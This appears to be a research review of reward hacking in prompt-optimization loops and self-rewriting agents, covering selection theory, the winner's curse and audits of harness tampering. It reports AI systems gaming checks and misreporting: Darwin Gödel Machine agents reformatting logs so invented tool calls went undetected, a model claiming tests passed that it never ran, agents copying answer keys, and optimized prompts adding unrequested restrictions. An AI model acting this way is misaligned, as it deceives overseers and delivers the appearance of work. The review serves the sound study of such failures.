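The gap between score and task has a common source, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026). People want many features in an answer, such as truth, tone and safety, but a grader reduces them all to one number, so different behaviors can receive the same score. For example, a grader that checks only the final answer gives the same score to a valid proof and an invented argument that reaches the right answer.

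Wang and colleagues' Proxy Compression Hypothesis combines compression of the objective, amplification, and co-adaptation. In amplification, optimization pushes a system toward the behaviors that the grader overrates. In co-adaptation, the grader and the system change in response to each other and may settle on shared blind spots. An outer loop with a fixed grader involves only compression and amplification. Co-adaptation begins if its developers repair the grader and run the loop again.

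Wang and colleagues also sort exploits into four levels: a system may exaggerate surface features that graders like, such as length; take a shortcut that produces the right answer without the right work; manipulate the judge; or alter the tests, tools or logs. They expect systems to move up these levels as they become more capable. In the GenProg case, a candidate with no understanding reached the highest level because it had permission to delete the answer files, which suggests that access matters at least as much as capability.

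A single number can leave out a great deal of information and still rank every candidate correctly, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. Reward hacking is therefore not an inevitable consequence of optimizing a compressed score. Compression makes gaming possible, but whether it happens depends on which mistakes the grader makes and which behaviors the search can reach.

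### The argument in symbols

Wahi's framework keeps these two questions apart. It reports no new experiments with language models, but it gives the three premises an exact form.

Let x be a task drawn from a set of tasks, and let y be the system's output, which for an agent can be the full record of a run. A policy π gives the probability of each output for each task, and π₀ is the policy before optimization. The intended reward R(x, y) measures how well the output does the task. The proxy reward R̂(x, y) is the score that the grader actually gives. Their averages are

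J(π) = E[R(x, y)] and Ĵ(π) = E[R̂(x, y)],

and the gap between them is g(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π). Suppose an agent really fixes 26% of bugs but scores 41%, as in the invented example. With rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, J is 0.26, Ĵ is 0.41, and g is 0.15.

The budget b limits how much optimization can take place, and Πₛ(b) is the policy class, the set of policies that optimization of type s can reach within that budget. Wahi distinguishes three places where optimization can act:

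- **Weights.** Training changes the model's parameters, and the budget consists of data and computing power.
- **Selection among outputs.** The system produces several answers to each task and returns the one with the highest score. The budget is the number of answers.
- **Persistent text.** An optimizer rewrites instructions, examples or memory that the model reads on every later task. The budget may be a number of edits or a maximum length.

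Gaming becomes possible when the class contains policies with a larger gap than the starting policy. The optimizer searches for the policy with the highest Ĵ, so it will pick one with a large gap if that is the easiest way to a high score. The clearest sign of this is a rise in Ĵ accompanied by a fall in J, but an exploit can also raise Ĵ and leave J unchanged.

The framework fits loops that rewrite prompts, such as GEPA, because they edit persistent text and select among the edits. It fits scaffold search less well, because a scaffold change can also expand what the agent can do. Wahi gives the example of a change that lets an agent read files. If its main effect is to expose the answer key, counting it as a short text edit leaves out the agent's new ability. The Darwin Gödel Machine and Meta-Harness can both make changes of this kind.

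### How far can selection move a system?

Selection among outputs is the easiest type to analyze. Best-of-n selection draws n outputs from the same starting policy and returns the one with the highest score. The usual measure of how much this changes the policy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under the new policy and its probability under the old one, averaged over the new policy's outputs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

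To calculate it, rank all possible outputs by score and give each a position u between 0 and 1. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on this line. The best of n draws has density nuⁿ⁻¹, which piles up near 1 as n grows. The divergence is the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹) under that density, and since log u averages −1/n, it comes to

log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 100 this is 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats. Many papers treated the formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound, because the derivation assumes that no two draws are the same. If the model has two possible outputs, each with probability one half, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, however many draws the system takes. The formula is close to exact when every output is rare, as is usual for long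 answers.

A bound on divergence also limits how much the gap can grow. If the grader's error always lies within a range of width M, then

|g(π) − g(π₀)| ≤ M√(d/2),

where d is the divergence. When both rewards run from 0 to 1, M can be as large as 2, and the gap cannot change by more than 2 in any case. With M = 2, the inequality therefore rules nothing out once d reaches 2, which the best-of-n formula allows from 20 draws onward. At 100 draws, the figure of 3.6 nats gives no protection on its own.

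Best-of-n selection can make any particular output at most n times as likely as before, so an exploit with a one-in-a-million chance per draw has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being selected from 100 draws.

Even this limit applies to only one round. Suppose that an exploit needs two separate changes and that each appears independently in 1% of rewrites. Both will appear together in about one rewrite in 10,000. But if the first change alone raises the score, a loop can keep it and build on it, finding the pair in about 200 rewrites on average. Repeated selection along a lineage can therefore reach exploits that a single large batch would almost never contain.

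### When a wrong score does no harm

Suppose a grader adds the same bonus c to every output's true score R, so that R̂ = R + c. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is still correct, so selecting the highest score still selects the best work. The gap between R̂ and R stays at c. Wahi uses this case to show that error alone doesn't produce gaming. The error has to favor some behaviors over others, and the search has to be able to reach those behaviors.

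A larger change doesn't always carry more risk. Wahi takes three equally likely outputs, all worthless, and a grader that mistakenly gives full marks to the second. One optimizer moves far from the starting policy, with a divergence of 0.280, but only toward the first output, so the gap between score and true value stays at 0.33. Another moves only slightly, with a divergence of 0.013, but toward the second output, which raises the gap to 0.40. Limits on the size of an edit have the same weakness, since one short line in a prompt can be the exploit.

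A further example has five possible outputs, two graders and best-of-n selection. Output *a* is common and worthless, with a 50% chance and a true reward of 0. Output *c* has a 16% chance and is the best, at 0.90. Grader A overrates two rare, poor outputs, *d* and *e*, which together have a 4% chance. Grader B overrates *a*. Wahi's numbers give these averages:

| Draws | Score, grader A | True quality, grader A | Score, grader B | True quality, grader B |
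|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

Under grader A, selection more than doubles true quality before the rare bad outputs start to win. By 100 draws, true quality is lower than with no selection, even though the score has kept rising. Under grader B, true quality falls from the second draw because the overrated output is already common.

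Wahi also tested a restricted optimizer as a stand-in for a prompt with a limited budget. Its final true quality was 0.60 under grader A, because it could not concentrate on the rarest output, and 0.04 under grader B. The restriction helped only where the exploit was hard to reach.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) covers both patterns in a more general analysis of selection with frozen weights. It proves that under certain mathematical conditions, which best-of-n meets, true quality has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. Quality can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, and an imperfect score doesn't guarantee any one of these. When quality rises and then falls, the paper calls the turning point the hacking threshold. Finding it requires some measure of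 true quality in addition to the score.

### Rare exploits and lucky winners

If 1% of a proposer's rewrites contain an exploit, by accident or otherwise, the chance that 100 independent rewrites include at least one is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If only one rewrite in a thousand contains an exploit, the chance drops to about 10%. The loop still has to select the exploit, and real proposals are not independent, since each responds to earlier ones.

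A version that doesn't cheat can also get the top score by luck, as the best of ten useless changes did on the invented benchmark. Among 100 equally good versions, the top scorer will appear about 2.5 standard deviations better than it is, because that is the average maximum of 100 draws from a bell curve. One standard deviation on that benchmark is 4 points, so a version whose true level is 20 will win with a score of about 30.

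Khalaf and colleagues call this overestimate the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overvalued the item. Honest versions with lucky scores compete with versions that game the benchmark. A version with an exploit worth 15 points would score about 35 and usually beat the luckiest honest version, while one with an exploit worth 5 points would usually lose to it. A noisy benchmark can therefore prevent small exploits from being selected for a round or two, but it also makes small real improvements harder to select.

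Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in running loops. Small Qwen models wrote four new versions of their own instructions each round, and the loop kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version. When the loop selected on 16 items, its final score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out items by 13 to 20 points. When it selected on 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

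GEPA had the same problem when run with 16 selection items. On question classification, its selection score implied a gain of 38.8 points, but the held-out gain was 19.2. On school mathematics, the score implied a 6.2-point gain for a program that was actually 0.9 points worse than the original. These figures concern the score GEPA selects on, whereas its developers' published gains come from separate test sets.

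Most of the rewrites did harm. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of them improved on the current version, depending on the model and task. Having so many harmful rewrites makes the bias worse, as a calculation by Hu and Tang illustrates. A rewrite that lowers performance by one standard deviation of the noise still has a 16% chance of looking like an improvement, and when it does, it looks about half a standard deviation better than the current version.

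Luck can also make a loop more conservative, because once a lucky version takes the lead, later versions have to beat its inflated score. Hu and Tang found results consistent with this, though they didn't isolate the cause. If the effect is real, it probably blocks small, legitimate improvements more than exploits, because an exploit can raise the score a lot at once.

*Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) tested three strategies for evolutionary search with language models on five tasks and found that comparing them on a single run each can make a worse strategy look best.

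Luck and gaming both inflate the score. A lucky version's score tends to fall when the loop tests it again, but an exploit that works on the grader will work again, including on held-out tasks if the same grader marks them. New tasks can expose memorized answers, but finding a scoring mistake that applies to every task takes a different grader or a person who looks at the work.

### How much of the steering comes from selection?

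The precedents from digital evolution rely on selection alone, but a modern loop may involve little selection. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², in which one research agent rewrites the code of another. In an eight-day run, it made 99 proposals and accepted seven. It accepted a proposal only if the new agent's average score on private data beat the best so far.

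There are about 15 billion ways to choose 7 steps out of 99, so the record of which proposals succeeded carries at most log₂ of that number, about 34 bits, or roughly as much as four characters of plain text. The final agent's code contains far more information, most of which must have come from somewhere else.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, used a similar counting argument to design leaderboards for machine-learning contests. Their leaderboard reports a new score only when an entry clearly beats the contestant's previous best. This leaves few possible feedback histories, which limits how closely contestants can fit their entries to the hidden test.

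The limit can still be loose. If a proposer sees only a 34-bit record of successes and failures, the same kind of argument guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the final version's score on 1,000 pass-or-fail items is within about 12 percentage points of its true level. With 100 items, it guarantees only that the score is within 37 points.

Actual proposers see much more than the record of acceptances. The proposer in AIDE² reads the code and grades of earlier agents and explores the files left by their evaluations, much as the one in Meta-Harness does. Information about a particular grader can reach the scaffold through the record of acceptances or through what the proposer reads, and the second route can carry far more. The proposer's training also gives it general knowledge of how to build agents, but that knowledge includes little about this grader's quirks.

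Using a language model to propose changes, instead of making them at random, changes the kind of cheating to expect. GenProg's edits were random, and one happened to delete the test files. A language model that reads which answers scored well can detect that the grader rewards a certain phrase and write that phrase into the prompt. It may treat this as following the grader's standards. Even if nobody intended to cheat, the model has aimed at the score, which random mutation cannot do.

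Selection still matters because picking out something rare takes few bits. Choosing a one-in-a-hundred rewrite takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, so 34 bits would be enough to select five such exploits in a row. Cheating in short runs therefore probably depends most on how often the proposer writes exploits, while selection determines which of them last. Srikanth and colleagues warn that a single falsely accepted rewrite becomes the base for every later proposal and can derail the rest of the search.

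Selecting on a score doesn't always increase reward hacking. On tasks that AIDE² never used for selection, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% with the starting agent to 32% with the final one, though Srikanth and colleagues could not identify which of the seven rewrites were responsible.

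## What cheating has been found in optimized prompts and self-rewritten agents?

AIDE²'s falling rate of reward hacking was observed in a single loop. Researchers running other loops have caught changes that raised the score without improving the work, including a prompt that flattered a particular judge and an agent that removed the markers its developers used to check on it. People usually noticed the cheating by reading the change or because a perfect score made them suspicious. Newer attempts to count such changes use language models to detect them, so the rates are much less certain than the individual cases.

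### The agent that removed the markers

The clearest case in a self-rewriting agent comes from a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM). Zhang and colleagues had noticed that when Claude 3.5 Sonnet's input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote made-up tool calls and results as plain text instead of calling its tools. In one log it reported that six tests had passed and explained what each one verified, although it had run none of them. The researchers had the DGM try to fix this problem.

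Each agent attempted only three software bugs, because the researchers reasoned that a model that invents tool use on one task will probably do so on others. The score measured only invented tool use, not whether the agent fixed the bugs. The scaffold wrote markers into the log whenever the model used a tool, so markers in the model's own text meant that it was imitating a tool call. On each task, an agent earned one point if the log contained no imitations, and a second point if the model also used real tools in every call. The final score was the average over the three tasks, from 0 to 2. The researchers told the agents not to change the markers and hid the code that searched for them.

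Two agents stood out in 150 rounds. One of them, Agent 96, scored 1.67. Its ancestors had first improved the record of tool use and then tried several fixes, such as deleting a claimed tool call from the text when the program could tell that no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues count this as real but partial progress. Deleting the false text is a little ambiguous as a fix, because it keeps the model from building on that text but also removes some of what the check detects.

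Agent 114, only two changes away from the original agent, scored a perfect 2.0. The second change replaced the marked log entries with entries in another format. The markers no longer entered the record, so the check found nothing even though the model was still inventing tool use. A loop that returned its highest-scoring agent would have returned this one. The change was specification gaming and also tampering, because it broke the record that the score depended on.

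It is harder to tell whether any part of the system meant to cheat, because the published code is consistent with either explanation. A comment in the new code describes the edit as a move to a structured format, and a programmer who didn't know about the check might have made the same edit to tidy the log. Selection on the score would then have kept the edit. But the agent had been explicitly told to leave the markers alone, so it had some reason to think they mattered.

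Zhang and colleagues also observed more frequent cheating when they did not hide the checking functions, though they give no counts. This suggests that some of the cheating came from the model that wrote the changes, which could fit them to a check it could read. If cheating came only from careless edits that happened to score well, hiding the check should make little difference, because selection uses the same score either way.

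Sakana AI, the Tokyo company where three of the DGM's researchers worked, ran into a similar problem in February 2025 with its AI CUDA Engineer. This system evolved ordinary programs rather than agents, rewriting common machine-learning operations as low-level code for Nvidia chips and searching for faster versions. Sakana announced speedups of 10 to 100 times, but outside programmers soon found that at least one of the published programs ran slower than the code it was meant to replace. The company then acknowledged that the system had exploited flaws in the evaluation code, which in some cases let a program skip the check for correct output.

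### Prompts fitted to a judge

Loops that optimize prompts for tasks a program can't score, such as writing an explanation a lawyer would accept, often use a second language model as the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running these loops in production, mostly on contract review and legal compliance.

In one case, an agent reviewed contract clauses and explained its verdicts. A judge compared each explanation with a human reviewer's and gave heavy weight to certain standard terms. The optimizer rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in identifying defects did not change. According to Wahi, nothing in the earlier edits had indicated to the optimizer that the judge favored keywords.

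The 80.0% is not necessarily less accurate than the 23.1%. In another example, the same kind of judge failed a correct explanation because it lacked an expected phrase, so the original prompt may have scored too low, and part of the rise could be a correction. Either way, the score rose by 57 points while the agent's skill at the task stayed the same.

The figures are also less precise than they look. Each comes from a single run, and the compliance test sets, where the judge compared explanations in this way, had at most 19 cases each. A set that small can't produce both 23.1% and 80.0% with the same number of scored cases, so either that number changed between the two measurements or Wahi pooled several sets.

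Another incident came from an early prototype that tuned a judge to match reference ratings of code quality from 1 to 5. One edit replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without ratings, and the surrounding code filled in a 3 for each missing one. The working judge had given too many 4s and 5s, so a constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the loop promoted the broken prompt. Wahi writes that only a human audit caught this, although the paper also lists it among the rejections logged by its automatic checks.

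The loop can also make an agent worse when the labels it optimizes against are wrong. In one case, a bug in the software that imported human feedback marked some faulty contracts as compliant, including one that lacked mandatory tax clauses. When the agent correctly flagged the missing clauses, the judge marked it wrong, so the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the prompt. This wasn't cheating, but the loop kept the change because it improved the score, which is the same reason it would keep a cheat.

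Agents also cheated in a more familiar way while working on their tasks. In early test runs, they found the expected answers in files left over from previous evaluations and copied them. On a set of 47 contract cases, these runs scored 100%, but the same agent scored 68.1% after Wahi removed the old files and the agent's tools. Across six test sets, every run that exploited the files scored 100%, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. One agent wrote in its recorded reasoning that it would output the expected text.

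Wahi discovered this by luck. The answer key for one of the 47 cases wrongly required the agent to report an ordinary period as a serious violation. No honest reading of the contract produces that answer, so a perfect score meant that the agents had seen the key. The model copied the answers, which it could do only because the scaffold gave it access to them. A loop that selected on these scores would have favored any version with the same access.

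Wahi's tally, a rough guide to frequency, lists 13 changes that automatic checks rejected or reversed over about fifty rounds of optimization. Six were reversed because they had lowered the score. Three would have had the agent read files or run commands, two contained too many worked examples, and the other two were the placeholder rubric and a case of copied answers. The keyword preamble isn't in the tally, probably because it broke no rule that a simple program could check. Wahi cautions in the later framework paper that these incidents did not come from a controlled comparison, so they provide little evidence about whether prompt optimization is more prone to gaming than other methods.

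### How often do optimized prompts overreach?

Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), in *PrefPO*, did run a comparison, on a milder behavior. Their tasks came from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of sentences. They kept the 148 of 541 tasks that GPT-4o failed at least once in 20 attempts, and let optimizers rewrite each task's prompt over 15 rounds. In TextGrad, one of the optimizers, a language model criticizes a prompt's output and then rewrites the prompt in response. PrefPO, the researchers' own optimizer, has a model compare the outputs of two prompts and then rewrites the prompt that lost.

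The researchers use "prompt hacking" for a prompt that adds restrictions the task doesn't contain to make a pass more likely. TextGrad turned a request for at least 50 sentences into a request for exactly 65. Other prompts lowered a 300-word limit to 200, or banned words that the task allowed. GPT-4.1 judged each prompt three times and decided by majority. It flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts, 37% of PrefPO's, and 31% from a PrefPO variant that was also told to make minimal changes.

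The extra restrictions improved performance little. TextGrad's prompts passed all 20 test runs on 84.5% of tasks and PrefPO's on 82.4%, a difference well within the margin of error. The minimal variant did so on 75.7%.

The same judge also flagged 12.8% of the original, unoptimized prompts. One of them asked for startup ideas for developing regions and added that the answer should be in English. The benchmark didn't check the language, so the judge treated the request for English as a hack. Singhal and colleagues therefore trusted the differences between methods more than the absolute rates.

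Even the differences may be partly due to length. TextGrad's prompts were on average 14.7 times as long as the originals, compared with 4.7 times for PrefPO's, and the judge was instructed to check every line, so longer prompts gave it more to object to. But correcting for length might remove some of the real effect, because added restrictions also make a prompt longer.

No human checked the hacking labels. Distyl AI's *PrefPO* (2026), a summary by the researchers' employer, reports that the team tuned the judge to detect hacking. That was reasonable given how many forms hacking takes, but it means the developers of one of the competing methods also built the detector.

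Calling all of this hacking stretches the term a little. An answer with 65 sentences passes a check for at least 50 and also satisfies the request as written, much as a person with a 300-word limit might sensibly aim for 280. The harm is that the prompt rules out good answers the user would have accepted, which the pass rate doesn't measure. This is less like cheating than adding a preamble that makes an unchanged explanation look better, and much less like cheating than copying an answer key. TextGrad's 86% mostly measures overcaution under pressure to pass.

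### An audit of released runs

All of these cases were found one at a time. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, reviewed the public records of whole runs. They covered four of the loops described earlier: the DGM, Hyperagents, AFlow and Meta Agent Search, which they call ADAS after the paper that introduced it. They also covered ScientistOne, an automated research system whose agents edit their shared workspace but don't evolve a scaffold. They used only the main runs from each original paper, so they probably left out the DGM's marker experiment.

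Each audit covers everything that changed in one round. In the opening illustration, most of the change is harmless, but after the program computes its accuracy, two lines replace the result with a fixed 1.0 before it is saved. The auditor has to find those two lines and give them two labels.

The first label names the part of the loop that fails: running a version, evaluating it, selecting among versions, recording results, or propagation, which means handing versions, records and memory on to later rounds. The second label names the broken obligation, which is one of seven:

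| Obligation | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches the event or value it stands for |
| Procedural integrity | An edit follows the procedure that governs a computation or decision |
| Authorization and access | Actions and the resources they reach stay within permitted limits |
| Protected artifacts and state | Protected files and data keep their required contents |
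| Provenance | Each item is tied to the right version, run and source |
| Completeness | Every required item is present when a judgment depends on it |

The overwritten accuracy is a recording failure that breaks representational fidelity.

The true labels for real changes are unknown, so Wang and colleagues planted examples to test their auditors. GPT-5.6 Sol inserted one to five pairs of edits into each recorded change from the DGM, Hyperagents and AFlow. In each pair, one edit broke an obligation, while the other was in the same place and seemed to do the same job but broke nothing. Because Sol wrote both edits, an auditor can't succeed just by recognizing Sol's coding style.

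Eight language models then tried to locate the planted violations. Sol itself found the most, 86.7%, but also flagged 9.3% of the harmless edits paired with them. For the audit of real runs, the researchers chose a cheaper model from the same family, GPT-5.6 Luna, which found 74.9% of the violations and flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. A small model they trained for the job found 83.4% but flagged 81.2% of the harmless edits, so it is useless without a second check.

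Luna reported findings in every system:

| System | Rounds with a finding | Findings per round | Findings carried by the final best agent | Harmless edits per round that would produce this rate through false alarms alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | No usable lineage records | About 29 |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 | About 20 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 | About 15 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 | About 5 |
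| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 | About 3 |

The last column is calculated from Luna's 6.3% error rate, assuming the auditor treats every harmless edit the way it treated the planted ones.

The researchers also traced the ancestors of the best agent in each run. In the DGM and Hyperagents, which ran for 80 to 100 rounds, findings from the first ten rounds were still active in the final agents. The shorter runs accumulated few findings, and several of AFlow's final agents had none.

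This persistence doesn't show that selection favored the tampering. A child agent starts as a copy of its parent's code, so any edit, whether a cheat, a typo or a good idea, survives until a later one removes it. A better test would be whether versions in which tampering was found left more descendants than similar versions without it. A broken record that nobody repairs can still distort every later round that relies on it.

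### Does a finding mean cheating?

Wang and colleagues introduce tampering as a change that raises measured performance without a corresponding gain in ability, but their two labels are broader. By design, neither depends on what the model intended or on whether the change benefited the new version, so a careless bug that drops a line from a log can count alongside an edit that fakes a score. An auditor can therefore apply the labels by comparing the code before and after, without guessing at motives, but it also means that 84.6% is not the share of ADAS rounds that involved cheating.

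The design of these systems is a reason to read the findings cautiously. In ADAS, the grader is outside the code that the meta agent writes. Luna classified 42% of its ADAS findings under execution, so many of them probably concern faults in how the new agent runs. In Hyperagents, 59% of the findings concern evaluation, although the agents could not reach the official evaluator. Those findings presumably involve code that the agents wrote to evaluate themselves, such as the tracker that compared scores across generations. A fault in that code could mislead the next meta agent, but it could not directly raise the official score.

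These breakdowns are uncertain. On the planted violations, Luna located the edit and named the right part of the loop only 40.2% of the time, and the right obligation 46.0% of the time. Among the violations it caught, it was right about 54% and 61% of the time, respectively.

### How many findings are false alarms?

Luna's 6.3% error rate applies to each harmless edit, and a round may contain many. If every edit carried the same independent risk, a round with ten harmless edits would produce at least one false finding 48% of the time (1 − 0.937¹⁰). False findings could account for AFlow's entire rate if each round had about three harmless edits. The DGM's rate would require about 15, which is less plausible but still possible for a change spread over several files.

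Ordinary edits are probably less likely to be falsely flagged. The harmless twins were hard cases because each was placed where a violation would be and appeared to do the same thing, so it often touched scoring, logging or selection. Most edits in a real run, such as rewording a prompt or adding a way to view part of a file, don't touch these and give an auditor little to suspect. If Luna flagged ordinary edits a tenth as often as the twins, the chance of at least one false finding in ten edits would be only about 6%.

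However, the researchers counted a false alarm only when Luna flagged a planted twin, so the error rate does not cover ordinary edits. They did not score flags on the surrounding code, which came from the real run, because nobody had verified that code. Real edits may also be sloppier than planted ones, and so harder to classify.

How much this matters depends on how rare tampering is. Suppose one edit in 50 is tampering and Luna catches 74.9% of those. Only about one in five of its findings would be correct if the false alarm rate were 6.3%, compared with about seven in ten if it were 0.63%. The published figures are consistent with either rate.

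Independent false alarms don't fully explain the ADAS rate, though. If they had occurred across 29 harmless edits per round and produced that rate, the average round would have had about 1.8 findings, but Luna reported 1.12. Nearly every round had a finding, but few had several. The cause could be a real defect that kept recurring, a normal feature of ADAS code that Luna wrongly flagged, or a tendency in Luna to report one problem per change. Reading twenty of those findings would do more to identify the cause than auditing another hundred rounds. Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of Luna's output by hand, but the main paper leaves the results to a supplement.

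The audit probably missed some violations too. Luna missed a quarter of the planted violations, and it may miss more in real runs. Sol, a model from the same family, wrote the planted violations, so both models may overlook the same kinds of tampering. Those kinds would be absent from the test and easy to miss in the audit.

The ranking of the systems may be no more informative than the rates. ADAS writes a whole new agent each round, while AFlow edits a workflow made largely from supplied parts, so an ADAS round contains more new code that could include a mistake or trigger a false alarm. A rate per edit would allow a fairer comparison. The evidence that some tampering occurred doesn't depend on Luna, since the researchers had already found real examples by hand in the released runs and used them to guide the planted ones. It remains unclear how common tampering is and how much of it raised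 a score.

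## Which loop designs produce less cheating?

Answering this question would require running several loop designs on the same tasks and counting the cheating under each. None of the studies below does this. AIDE² comes closest, because its developers measured reward hacking at three points in one run, on tasks the loop had never used.

### Two scores in AIDE²

AIDE² nests one search inside another. In the inner loop, a research agent receives working code and a metric, edits the code until a fixed dollar budget runs out, and hands in one version. It sees a public score as it works. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first agent's code, including its rule for deciding which attempt to build on. The outer loop then grades the rewritten agent by

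g = (1/T) Σ r_priv(x̂ₜ),

where T is the number of tasks, x̂ₜ is the solution the agent handed in for task t, and r_priv is that solution's score on private data that the agent never sees. The outer loop selects on g alone.

Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI used three kinds of task: training machine-learning models, writing algorithms for competition-style puzzles, and improving the prompts and context handling of other agents. Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote the agents, and the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash ran inside every agent they graded. Each agent had the same budget per task, so a rewrite couldn't score higher by spending more.

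When a loop selects on a second score, an inner agent gains nothing in selection by overfitting its public score. This seems to have made a difference in three runs, where about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that had a grade had beaten the current best on the public score. A loop that selected on the public score would have kept them, although some probably scored well by luck and weren't exploiting anything.

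The outer agent still reads the private grade after every round, so the loop could gradually overfit to the private data over 99 proposals. To check, the researchers ran the agents on four outside benchmarks. On FML-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, the average improvement rose from 15.0% with the starting agent to 19.9% with the final one. AIDE_human, Weco's production agent, which people developed over two years, reached 19.6%.

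### The falling rate of reward hacking

The test for reward hacking used GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. Each agent rewrote kernels to run faster and saw only their speed in isolation. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train GPT-2 or one of two image models, which gave 38 pairs of a kernel and a training program. A pair counted as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 1.02 times as fast in isolation and either lost over half of that speedup during training or crashed.

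Of 38 pairs, the starting agent hacked on about 21 (55%), the agent from step 47 on about 15 (39%), the final agent on about 12 (32%), and AIDE_human on about 15 (39%). If the starting and final agents hacked at the same rate, a difference of nine or more pairs would still occur about one time in twenty. This estimate treats the pairs as independent, which they aren't, because one kernel can appear with several training programs. The three-pair difference between the final agent and AIDE_human could easily be chance.

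The measure also counts failures that aren't cheating. A kernel that crashes in training may just have a bug. If the second measurement times the whole training program, a legitimate kernel can fail, because doubling the speed of a step that takes a tenth of the time speeds up the whole program by only about 5%. An agent can also lower its rate by failing to speed up kernels at all. The fall from 55% to 32% may therefore reflect better engineering as much as less cheating.

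The rates come from the system's developer and cover a single lineage, the main run. The developer published no rates for two further runs, one of which accepted two rewrites and the other four.

The cause is also unknown. The final agent adds a fixed reminder to every prompt that asks for code, telling the model that private data will decide the score and that it should prefer robust solutions. That reminder could account for the whole fall in cheating, and a designer could easily have written it by hand. Adding it to the starting agent and repeating the kernel test would be an easy way to find out. Even if the reminder explains the whole fall, the private grade may have contributed, because it rewards solutions that hold up on unseen data and so makes the loop more likely to keep such a reminder.

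Other changes could also have contributed. The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring attempt and reread its full history, whereas the final agent divides its effort among five strategies and reads short summaries. The loop also added a rule against choosing attempts with lucky scores, but this can't have contributed, because the rule never changed the choice when the researchers replayed it on the held-out runs.

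Srikanth and colleagues also point to a bug that the system repaired but might have exploited. One task's held-out scoring script crashed on all its test cases whenever a single case failed, and the final agent contains a patch that prevents this. The repair is weak evidence of honesty because it would raise the agent's score by restoring credit for the cases that passed, so selection would favor it just as it would favor an exploit. The patch also suggests that code under the loop's control could change how at least one held-out score was computed.

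### Longer tasks and longer searches

The kernel runs lasted only 20 steps, and other work from the same company suggests that reward hacking grows with the length of the task and of the search. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build 30 programs from written specifications, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run visible tests that checked one feature at a time. Held-out tests combined features that the specification already required. In the database task, for example, visible tests checked joining, grouping and filtering separately, while a held-out test could use all three in one query. The paper measures reward hacking as the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

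Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The largest gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000.

In one run, Codex had to write a C compiler using AIDE, the search strategy that AIDE² descends from. AIDE tends to build on the attempt with the best visible score. In one attempt, Codex wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. In another, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, and the search selected this exploit over the real compiler.

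Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces failed in combination. Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad. They also tested a C compiler that Claude had written under human supervision, and it had a gap of 14.5 points, mostly because it accepted invalid programs. That compiler was never tuned to these tests, so its gap can't come from gaming the visible ones, and part of any gap on that task is probably due to harder held-out tests. The median gap for AIDE runs on the same task was 55 points, much of which harder tests don't explain.

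Changing the search strategy didn't reliably reduce cheating. *SpecBench* compares AIDE with two simpler loops, one that keeps refining its latest attempt and one that keeps its best so far. Claude Code had gaps of 43 to 48 points with all three. Codex had its largest gap when the loop kept the best attempt, while OpenCode, an open-source agent, had its largest with AIDE. Stronger models had smaller gaps, and the model mattered more than the search strategy. Longer searches did not close the gap, and in the worst runs it often widened.

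Adding visible tests that combined features had mixed effects. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. Richer tests seem to help when an agent can do the work but lacks the feedback to guide it, which limits how much a designer can gain by improving the benchmark alone.

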